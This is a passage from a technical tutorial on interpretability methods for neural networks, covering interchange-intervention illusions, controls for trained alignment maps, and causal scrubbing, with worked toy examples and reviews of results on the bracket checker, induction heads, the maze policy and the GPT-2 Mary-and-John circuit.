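$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\; 0.5)$$

The verb becomes plural because the diagonal carries some of the gender difference into the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the other way gives (0, −1.5), which is singular. We would expect both results if the model gave women plural verbs and men singular ones.

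A rotation is enough for this example. *Parasite Features* proves a more general version for invertible linear maps, which can also stretch the change to any size. The theorem requires a direction that separates the inputs into two classes and a direction that controls the output. These directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts. The classes must also be tight enough and far enough apart. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions.

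The same mechanism causes the subspace-patching illusion that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* described in 2023. One direction distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the other would affect the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between normal inputs. Patching along a diagonal between the two changes the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output. Wu and colleagues pointed out in reply that even a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that don't affect later layers. Part of a genuine swap can therefore lie in those directions, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the effect is an illusion.

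*Parasite Features* treats the 2023 illusions as a special case. The general case requires only two directions that are unrelated in the task. Neither direction has to be completely unused by the network, and the output direction doesn't have to be dormant. The swapped activation can land in a region where activations from other inputs often fall, so checking for unusual activations may not reveal the problem.

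In the experiments, the map first rotated the activation and then applied an unrestricted linear map to two coordinates, one of which was swapped. With this map, the subject's gender appeared to have strong control over verb number in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, stronger than rotations alone could show. This result is not credible, because without a swap the model doesn't use a plural verb for a female subject.

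An arithmetic case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for the carried 1, as an interpretability benchmark had suggested. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations failed to find the variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Using that map to replace the carry in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts.

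Two further checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the researchers found with the map. First, they moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving activations along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced their own verb form. Second, the researchers deleted the two-dimensional subspace, which reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random subspaces. The subspace may therefore contribute slightly, and other parts of the model may compensate for its loss, but addition doesn't depend on it.

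### Controls for a trained map

The most basic control is to train the same map on an untrained copy of the network, with the same data and number of steps. If IIA is about as high there as on the trained network, it can't be evidence for anything the network learned. This control would have disqualified the eight-layer RevNet on the original Pythia test. It may not catch parasite features, since they rely on directions that a network acquires in training.

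Test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could memorise. For sentences about people, that means new names and preferably new sentence patterns. The Pythia experiment showed that a random split by sentence is too weak.

It also makes sense to start with the simplest map and report IIA at each step up, from single coordinates to rotations, other linear maps and increasingly large RevNets, because a simpler map can do less of the computing itself. IIA should appear next to the network's ordinary accuracy on the task. If IIA is clearly higher, the map is supplying answers that the network cannot produce by itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this even with linear maps.

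Another baseline is the IIA for a wrong algorithm. This can be a rival that computes the same answers differently, or an absurd one, such as a rule that verbs agree with gender. If the map fits these algorithms as well as it fits the real hypothesis, a high IIA is weak evidence for that hypothesis. Even if the map passes this test, deleting the subspace it found and plotting where normal activations fall can reveal a parasite feature.

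The equivalent precautions for gradient edits are to validate the edit with a separate probe, check that other properties have stayed the same, and make a prediction about the output that is specific enough to be proved wrong. A researcher who swaps whole activations has no map to train and can skip most of these checks, but the swap simultaneously changes every concept that the activation encodes.

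## Running a causal scrubbing test

Causal scrubbing also swaps whole activations, but the researcher predicts that performance will stay the same. With DAS, the researcher predicts how a swap will change the network's answer. Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, the kind of swap used in DAS, as two popular ways to check whether a proposed mechanism causes a behaviour.

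Many tests of a proposed mechanism replace only the activations outside it. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations inside the mechanism, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This amounts to intervening on every connection in the network, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out.

### Writing down the hypothesis

In a simpler version of the earlier toy example, a network receives two whole numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and outputs "true" if either exceeds 3. Units A, B and C each receive both numbers, and unit D computes the answer from their outputs. A researcher suspects that A checks $x_1$, B checks $x_2$ and C does nothing useful.

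Redwood Research turn such a suspicion into a formal hypothesis with three parts:

- a graph $G$ of the network's computations, here with the nodes A, B, C and D;
- a simpler graph $I$, the interpretation, in which A′ is "$x_1$ exceeds 3", B′ is "$x_2$ exceeds 3", and D′ is true if A′ or B′ is;
- a correspondence $c$, which links A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D.

C has no counterpart in the interpretation, so under the hypothesis it is irrelevant. Missing arrows are also part of the hypothesis. No arrow runs from $x_2$ to A′, so A should not depend on $x_2$ in any way that matters.

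$G$ must give the same results as the network on every input in the dataset. Every arrow in $I$ must have a counterpart in $G$, and each node of $I$ must have its own counterpart. Both graphs include the correct label and the loss, so the test evaluates an explanation of why the network does well on a particular dataset. If the interpretation gets some inputs wrong, the network should get them wrong too.

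The correspondence doesn't specify how A encodes its result. A could output 1 for yes and 0 for no, or 17 and −4, and the test would be the same. The researcher therefore has no map to train, and the test checks only whether A treats equivalent inputs alike.

### The two permitted replacements

Say the network is processing (5, 2), for which the right answer is "true". The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement.

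**Equivalent inputs.** A's activation can come from any input that gives A′ the same value, and B's from any input that gives B′ the same value, so (8, 0) would work for either. D's activation can come from any input that makes D′ true, including (0, 9), where the other number is responsible for the answer.

**Irrelevant inputs.** C's activation, the value of $x_2$ that A reads, and the value of $x_1$ that B reads can each come from any input.

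In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same two numbers, so the researcher can't give each of them a different input. Redwood Research therefore redraws the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The example has six paths, because each number can reach D through A, B or C. The researcher can then replace an activation by changing the copies of the input that feed into it.

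The algorithm makes as many replacements as the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output:

```
scrub(node, x):                # node is in the interpretation
    if node is an input: return its value on x
    r = a random input from the dataset
    for each part p that feeds this node's partner in the network:
        if p is the partner of a node q that feeds this node:
            y = a random input on which q has the same value as on x
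            activation[p] = scrub(q, y)
        else:
            activation[p] = the value of p on r
    run the partner on these activations and return the result
```

The researcher runs this from the loss node for many random inputs $x$ and averages the results. A single run on (5, 2) might go as follows:

1. D′ is true for (5, 2). The algorithm draws (0, 9), for which D′ is also true, and D now has to match (0, 9) instead.
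2. For (0, 9), A′ is false. The algorithm draws (2, 5), for which A′ is also false, and A reads $x_1 = 2$ from it. A reads $x_2 = 6$ from a random input, (4, 6).
3. B′ is true for (0, 9). B reads $x_2 = 7$ from (3, 7), and $x_1 = 1$ from a random input, (1, 1).
4. C reads both its numbers from another random input, (9, 0).
5. A finds that 2 doesn't exceed 3, B finds that 7 does, and D answers "true". This is still the right answer for (5, 2), although neither of the original numbers is left anywhere in the run.

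Matching each activation separately can take a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that the number of paths grows exponentially and each path needs part of a run of the network. In a transformer with 12 layers, a path can pass through or skip each of 24 attention and MLP blocks, which makes about 17 million paths even before separating heads or positions. A vague hypothesis needs few separate draws, because the algorithm computes the parts it treats as irrelevant normally, on one random input. In Redwood Research's tests on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, runs for the most detailed hypothesis each combined up to 51 inputs.

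### Why resample instead of using zero or the mean?

To test whether a unit is irrelevant, researchers have often set its activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over the dataset (mean ablation). Redwood Research argue that neither method fits their question, which is whether the activation carries information the network needs for this task, rather than whether the network would work just as well without the unit. A resampled activation keeps the usual properties of that unit's activations but has no link to the current input.

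The example shows what can go wrong. Suppose A and B each output 1 or 0, and D answers "true" when their sum exceeds some threshold. A threshold of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7 give the same answer on every normal input, because the sum is always 0, 1 or 2. Yet the two networks can respond differently when the researcher ablates A:

| Replacement for A | Error, threshold 0.5 | Error, threshold 0.7 |
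|---|---|---|
| Zero | 24% | 24% |
| Mean (0.6) | 16% | 24% |
| Resampled | 19.2% | 19.2% |

With a threshold of 0.5, a constant 0.6 from A makes D output "true" every time, which is wrong for the 16% of inputs where neither number exceeds 3. With a threshold of 0.7, D's output always matches B's, which is wrong for the 24% of inputs where only $x_1$ exceeds 3. The error depends on the threshold because the mean is a value A never normally takes. When A is 0 or 1, as it is under resampling, both thresholds give the same output. Resampling changes A's value 48% of the time, and the change affects the output only when $x_2$ is at most 3, so the error is 0.48 × 0.4 = 19.2% for both networks.

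Setting a unit to a constant value can also hide its role. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a hypothetical network in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of Redwood Research's post. The network trained with dropout and learned to fall back on module M3 whenever module M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero activates the backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the network a plausible but wrong signal, so the backup stays off and performance falls.

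Resampling doesn't guarantee a normal state either. The network produced each activation, but they may never occur together in an ordinary run.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these replacements on one scale. It uses pairs of true and false statements and varies how strongly a unit signals the difference. A dose of +1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. Zero and mean ablation give different doses for different prompts, depending on the data. A resampled activation should have the dose of the input it came from, so a single draw may preserve the signal or reverse it. Only the average over many draws tests whether the link to the input matters.

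The choice of replacement can change the results a lot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup attention heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation, so resampling isn't the best choice for every purpose.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is normally an arbitrary replacement value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. Zero can be a sensible choice in a network designed for it, however. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks whose normalisation was chosen to give zero a special meaning in the residual stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement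 value, the output measure and the reference data implicit, although readers need all three to interpret the result.

### Measuring how much performance survives

Redwood Research report the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{permuted}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{permuted}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the untouched network's average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after all the replacements, and $L_{\text{permuted}}$ is its loss when the researcher shuffles the correct labels among the inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to $L_{\text{permuted}}$. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

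In the example, the loss can simply be the error rate. The untouched network makes no errors, so $L_{\text{model}}$ is 0%.

The right answer is "false" when both numbers are at most 3, which happens for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of inputs, and "true" for the other 84%. After the labels are permuted, an input's label disagrees with the network's answer with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 26.9%.

Under the correct hypothesis, A's new $x_1$ is always on the same side of 3 as the $x_1$ it has to match, so A's output fits the hypothesis. The same goes for B and $x_2$. D's answer is therefore always right, so the scrubbed error is 0% and the hypothesis recovers 100%.

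**A wrong hypothesis.** Now suppose the researcher claims that A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 5, and is right about everything else. The inputs fall into three groups:

- If $x_2$ exceeds 3 (60% of inputs), the right answer is "true", and D′ is true as well.
- If $x_2$ is at most 3 and $x_1$ exceeds 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), the right answer is again "true", and so is D′.
- If $x_2$ is at most 3 and $x_1$ is at most 5 (0.4 × 0.6 = 24%), D′ is false. But the right answer is "true" when $x_1$ is 4 or 5 and "false" when it is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

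The algorithm may exchange inputs between the groups where D′ is true, but this does no harm because the network answers "true" for all of them. Where D′ is false, it treats all values of $x_1$ from 0 to 5 as interchangeable. The original $x_1$ exceeds 3 with probability 1/3, and so does its replacement. They give different answers with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the scrubbed error is 24% × 4/9 = 10.7%. The loss recovered is

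$$\frac{26.9 - 10.7}{26.9 - 0} \approx 60\%$$

The same calculation for other claims gives:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 3 | 0% | 100% |
| A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 4 | 6.4% | 76% |
| A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 5 | 10.7% | 60% |
| A is irrelevant | 19.2% | 29% |
| A and B are both irrelevant | 26.9% | 0% |

The scores rank these hypotheses sensibly, but a score of 60% is hard to interpret. It doesn't mean 60% of the hypothesis is right. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) treats recovering most of the loss as proof that an activation corresponds to a particular variable. By that standard, the claim that A checks for numbers above 5 would pass.

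A score of zero on this scale is also worse than uninformed guessing. Always answering "true" would be wrong 16% of the time, which corresponds to 40% recovered. Shuffling the labels gives a higher loss than a sensible guess because the network still gives confident, varied answers that no longer match the labels. Redwood Research chose this baseline because they want to explain the network's guesses, and they concede that the percentage means little as a fraction. In a later comment under their post, a team member said that thinking they knew what "loss explained" meant had been a substantial mistake.

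It therefore makes sense to report the percentage with the raw losses, the loss of a constant guess and the scores of a few rival hypotheses. In the example, the hypothesis's score of 60% is clearly better than the 29% for ignoring A, but a threshold of 4 scores 76%, so the hypothesis can't be exactly right.

### Choices that affect the result

A researcher can split the network into nodes in any way that leaves its output unchanged. The residual stream is a sum, so each attention head's contribution can be a separate node, and everything else can go into one node called "other terms". Redwood Research reduced their bracket checker to five computations this way. They also copy a node when different parts of the network use its output for different purposes.

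A particularly useful rewrite splits an activation $h$ into a predicted part and a remainder:

$$h = \varphi(x) + \big(h - \varphi(x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the researcher's formula for what the activation should be. In the bracket checker, one head seemed to encode the proportion of open brackets, and $\varphi$ turned this proportion into a predicted activation. The hypothesis is that only the predicted part matters, so the remainder can come from any input. If the formula is poor, the remainder still contains information that the network needs, and performance drops. The formula should be fitted to data not used in the test, because a flexible formula could otherwise memorise the activations.

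More specific claims permit more replacements, which give the hypothesis more chances to fail. Suppose the hypothesis falsely claims that A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 1. If the researcher makes claims only about A and B, the scrubbed error is 12.0% and the hypothesis recovers 55%. If the researcher also claims that D depends only on whether A′ or B′ is true, the error rises to 14.6% and the hypothesis recovers 46%. For example, (3, 2) and (0, 9) both count as "true" under this hypothesis, so D may now take its input from (0, 9) when the network is run on (3, 2), even though the network gives different answers for the two.

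A higher score is no reason to prefer a vague hypothesis to a more detailed one. On the bracket checker, the share of performance recovered fell from 88% to 72% as the claims became more detailed. Starting with a broad hypothesis and adding one claim at a time shows which claim lowers the score.

**Choosing a dataset.** The dataset determines which behaviour the test covers and which replacements are available. A replacement must match the interpretation's value exactly, and exact matches are hard to find for continuous quantities and rare combinations. Redwood Research give the example of a text with particular names at particular positions, which may be the only such text on the web. The algorithm would then replace the activation with itself, so the hypothesis would pass untested. Researchers should check how many different matches each input has. They can allow approximate matches, although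 Redwood Research found that this raised conceptual problems they had not solved. Splitting off a remainder, as above, is often easier, because the predicted part can keep its value while the remainder changes. If two features always agree in the dataset, no choice of replacements can distinguish them.

Irrelevant parts can take their activations from the same random input or from different ones. Suppose C consists of two units that output $+x_1$ and $-x_1$, so their outputs always cancel. If both units take their activations from the same random input, they still cancel and nothing changes. If they take them from different inputs, D receives noise that is normally absent. Sharing an input tests whether the two units together carry anything important, while using separate inputs tests whether each is irrelevant regardless of the other.

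Redwood Research use the same random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed a given node, and pick a new one for each node. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one node or as twelve separate heads. Other rules are possible, so a paper should specify which rule it used.

**How many samples to draw.** With an error rate of $p$ and $n$ independent runs, the standard error is

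$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the wrong hypothesis with 10.7% error, 100 runs give a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, or about 11 points of loss recovered. That is too large to distinguish this hypothesis reliably from the claim about numbers above 4. With 2,000 runs, the number Redwood Research used for the bracket checker, the standard error falls to 0.7 percentage points, or 2.6 points of loss recovered. Losses based on log-probabilities usually need more runs because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

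### Testing a claim that came from a probe

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, which researchers should then test by other means. Causal scrubbing can provide such a test for nonlinear and kNN probes as well as linear ones, since it needs only the concept's label on each input and not a direction. A researcher who has found a concept in some activation can proceed as follows:

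1. Choose a task where the network's answer should depend on the concept, and measure its normal loss.
2. Replace the activation with its value on a random input where the concept has the same value, and measure the loss again.
3. Do the same with random inputs where the concept has a different value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on other activations of the same kind, chosen at random, as a control.

Suppose that unit A in the example merely stores $x_1$, and that D compares it with 3. A good nonlinear probe could then tell from A, with perfect accuracy, whether $x_1$ exceeds 3, whether it exceeds 5, and whether it is odd. All three concepts are present, but replacing A's activation gives quite different error rates:

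| Concept | Same value | Different value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ exceeds 3 | 0% | 40% |
| $x_1$ exceeds 5 | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| $x_1$ is odd | 19.2% | 19.2% |

For oddness, it makes no difference whether the concept matches, so the network doesn't use it for this task. For "exceeds 5", a match clearly helps, because the concept overlaps with the one the network uses. But errors remain even when it matches, so the concept doesn't capture everything that matters about this activation. Only "exceeds 3" passes both parts of the test.

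If both kinds of replacement do little harm, the network may not use the activation, or another part may supply the same information. Both can do great harm, even when the concept matters, if the activation also carries other information that the answer depends on. This is likely when replacing the entire residual stream at an important position. It can help to replace a smaller component, such as one head's output, or to choose source inputs that also match on the other variables the answer depends on.

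Another option is to shift the activation by the difference between the average activations for the concept's two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This can miss a nonlinear concept altogether. In the earlier example with four clusters, both averages are at (0, 0), so the shift would be zero.

Causal scrubbing itself makes only replacements that should be harmless, so it doesn't include replacements where the concept differs. Redwood Research considered adding harmful ones but worried that they could push the network into states it never normally reaches, which might make a correct hypothesis fail. A safer comparison is to draw the second set of replacements from all inputs, whatever the concept's value. In the example, that gives 19.2% error for all three concepts, because it amounts to treating A as irrelevant.

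*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) used this safer comparison on a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The hypothesis was that 11 channels (sets of activations covering the whole maze) depend only on where the cheese is. The researchers replaced these channels with their values from other mazes and measured the average change in the network's probabilities for each move, over 30 mazes:

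| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese-tracking" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Matching the cheese's position reduced the change for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones, which is evidence that the position matters. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese-tracking channels caused 70% as much change as replacing them from any maze, and more change than replacing random channels. The paper acknowledges that this result is weaker than expected if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggests that the chosen channels may have larger effects on behaviour than most. That could explain why replacing them caused more change than replacing random channels, but if cheese position were all that mattered about them, replacing them from a maze with the cheese in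 the same place should have changed almost nothing.

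## What causal scrubbing has found beside activation patching

The best-documented causal scrubbing results come from four fairly small networks. Researchers already had an explanation for each, usually from patching, ablation or inspecting attention patterns. Scrubbing supported part of each explanation but also showed that it was incomplete.

### The bracket checker

This network is a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Redwood Research had already concluded that two heads check the overall count and a third checks the running total.

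Under their first formal hypothesis, only these three heads pass anything important to the output, and the two counting heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. A corrected version, in which the counting heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket, recovered 93%. The two versions agree on most strings, so the mistake lowered the score only slightly, and the 88% figure alone would not have revealed it.

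From there, Redwood Research added claims about where the heads get their information:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads do the two checks | 93% |
| ... and the counting heads get the count from one early head | 88% |
| ... and the third head gets a running total for each position | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

These percentages look better than they are. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. On the same scale, where shuffled labels (a loss of 4.30) score 0% and the untouched network (almost no loss) scores 100%, this program scores 87%. Under the full hypothesis, the scrubbed network does worse than that. One of the researchers conceded this in a comment, but still thought the result meaningful. The scrubbed network is very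 confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and rescaling its confidence would probably make it do much better than the constant guess.

The 88% for the early head should also be compared with a baseline. When the researchers gave the counting heads that head's output from a random string, the score was still 84%, so the claim that this head supplies the count accounts for about four points of the score.

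Using a more ordinary measurement, the researchers found a flaw that the 93% does not reveal. For each string, they calculated how far one counting head pushed the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". Some strings pass the count check and fail only the running total, so the head should have pushed the answer for these towards "balanced", but for about half of them it pushed towards "unbalanced". The head evidently does something besides counting, which was much easier to see in a plot of individual strings than in an average loss.

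### Claims that pass one at a time

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Dursley", which the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later "Durs", an induction head raises the score for "ley". Like any attention head, it compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and the comparison determines where it copies a *value* from.

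In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so the first "ley" is marked as coming after "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it. The induction head's queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys only on the first-layer head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research's detailed write-up, tests this on a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The test texts end in tokens after which repetition tends to help predict the next token. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An ordinary patching experiment would end with this result, which shows that these heads matter on this kind of text.

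The researchers then used that increase of 0.053 as their scale. A score of 0% here means that the induction heads contribute nothing, which is a different zero from the shuffled labels used for the bracket checker, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. They scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then all together. The last column is the product of the three separate scores, which the write-up does not report:

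| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Revision 1 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Revision 2 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Revision 3 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Revision 4 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Revision 5 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The revisions were as follows.

1. All the first-layer heads may contribute, but only through their average attention pattern. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes how the token looks to the second layer in a predictable way.
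2. Queries and keys may depend on the last three tokens. The induction heads may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do.
3. The marking head and three others run normally when they feed the queries and keys. Those three often attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so an average pattern describes them badly. This version scores highest, but it says little about what the four heads do.
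4. The three heads count as attending only to the current token when they feed the queries, and any difference from that can come from another text. This is more specific than revision 3 and costs five points.
5. The marking head behaves differently around certain tokens, such as curly quotation marks, "a" and "to", so its attention pattern may come only from a place of the same type, ordinary or exceptional.

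The products match the joint scores to within about a point in every row. An account can therefore do tolerably well claim by claim and badly as a whole without any unusual interaction between the claims. An induction head is useful only if it looks in the right place and copies the right thing, so each inaccurate claim removes a share of the benefit the others have left. Ten claims that each preserve 90% would together preserve about 35%. A researcher who patches one site at a time would not measure this combined loss.

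Most of these hypotheses specify only which routes through the model matter, and an activation on an important route usually keeps its real value. The 86% score is therefore mainly evidence about where the information travels, and much weaker evidence about what it means. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) developed this narrower kind of test into a separate method in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, and used it to refine the explanation of induction heads. The scores also depend on the text used, and they fall when the loss is measured on all tokens.

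### What the cheese channels carry

The claim about the maze network concerned what information some of its channels carry. The network was trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In other mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network and picked out 11 that seemed to track the cheese.

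*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* tested these channels at "decision squares", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, replacing the 11 channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The paper infers that the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position and weakly through something else. The difference between 40% and 11% is much clearer than the earlier one between 1.26% and 0.88%, probably because the cheese ought to matter most at decision squares.

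The researchers also set a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, which often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This experiment couldn't have revealed the 11%, because a successful edit doesn't show what else a channel carries. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

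### The Mary-and-John circuit

The largest gap between an ablation score and a scrubbing score comes from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues attributed the model's completion of the sentence about Mary and John to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. They mainly checked this by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The model kept 87% of its normal preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the scores for the two names.

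Variengien, who had worked on the original study, later scrubbed the same circuit. The replacement sentences had the same template but random names. When all the MLPs on the circuit's routes could run normally, 50% of the preference remained. In a more specific version, which allowed only direct connections between the heads inside the circuit, 22% remained.

Variengien gives two reasons for the difference from 87%. First, resampling does more damage here than averaging, because it supplies the wrong names instead of a blend of names. Second, the original check works on whole heads, so a head in the circuit keeps its real output along every route, including routes that aren't in the hypothesis. Scrubbing preserves that output only along the routes in the hypothesis.

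The results also vary widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, so the differences between 87%, 50% and 22% are real. But if the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the scrubbed model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about a fifth of sentences in the first test and over a third in the second. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than one would expect from the 87%, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. Many more routes matter, and nobody has a short description of them.

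Averaging had already misled the team once. In an early version of the study, they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same kind. All of these sentences repeat a name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one. Replacing the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to have little effect. The team fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

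Even a fully faithful circuit would explain the model's behaviour only on the sentences tested. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find circuits using one narrow prompt format, although language models handle many formats for the same task. For another format, a model might use the same heads in the same way, use them differently, or use entirely different heads.

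### When the network repairs itself

In self-repair, other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have removed. The backup heads described earlier, which take over from this circuit's three name-copying heads, are an early example.

Self-repair can occur without a dedicated spare because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, keeping its overall size about the same. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else contributes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the second vector to length 0.8. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, the second vector is rescaled to length 1 instead, and its influence on the output rises by 25%.

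A component that normally lowers the answer's score can also hide the effect of removing other components. One attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from the prompt. If a researcher removes the heads that raise that word's score, this head lowers it less, so the score drops by less than the removed heads had contributed.

Causal scrubbing avoids some of this because the name-copying heads keep working when a hypothesis correctly includes them, so the backups don't take over. The hypothesis can then treat backups that contribute little in ordinary runs as irrelevant, with little effect on the scrubbed model's performance. That is right for explaining how the model normally finds the name, but it would be a serious omission when predicting what happens after someone deletes the name-copying heads. A researcher who plans to modify the network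 needs ablation results as well, because scrubbing tests an explanation of the intact network.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit turns out to depend on details that few readers would notice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace whole units, single connections or entire routes;
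- which replacement values to use;
- which token positions to replace;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one;
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it.

The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

It then varies them on the Mary-and-John circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Replacing activations at every position, rather than only at the positions outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the score. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with single connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. A score over 100% means that the parts outside the circuit normally work against the right answer, so the model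 does better without them.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 0.5 in another, and the circuit alone does so by 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On the real circuit, dividing first also gave much higher percentages. Some individual sentences reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's gap between the two names was close to zero.

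These choices also affect which circuit is correct. The paper shows this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because it was compiled from a program. The program reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, while resampling it changes nothing. So the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

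Causal scrubbing always resamples, so it does not test whatever is constant across the dataset. In the Mary-and-John task, that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. This is reasonable, but scrubbing scores computed with different replacement sentences measure different things.

The compiled transformer was a test case for automated circuit search, which finds circuits without a hypothesis. ACDC, the best-known such method, works backwards from the output, ablating each connection in turn and discarding those that make little difference. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because the reference circuit used to check them assumed zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. When the reference circuit also assumed resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

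In a comment on Redwood Research's post, an ACDC author describes ACDC as mostly a way to develop hypotheses and causal scrubbing as mostly a way to test them. ACDC needs only a dataset and a measure of performance, and it returns an unlabelled diagram of connections. Both methods are slow, ACDC because networks have many connections and causal scrubbing because networks have many routes. The division between them isn't strict, since Redwood's researchers also search by resampling each part, keeping the parts that matter most, and repeating this on whatever feeds into them.

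### How scrubbing relates to causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction describes causal scrubbing, ordinary patching and the interchange interventions behind DAS in the same terms. Scrubbing and interchange interventions both swap activations between inputs, but they differ in which swaps they make and what they compare.

Let $N(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and $N_i(x)$ its output after a set of swaps $i$. Let $H(x)$ and $H_i(x)$ be the same for the hypothesised algorithm. An interchange test checks whether

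$$N_i(x) = H_i(x)$$

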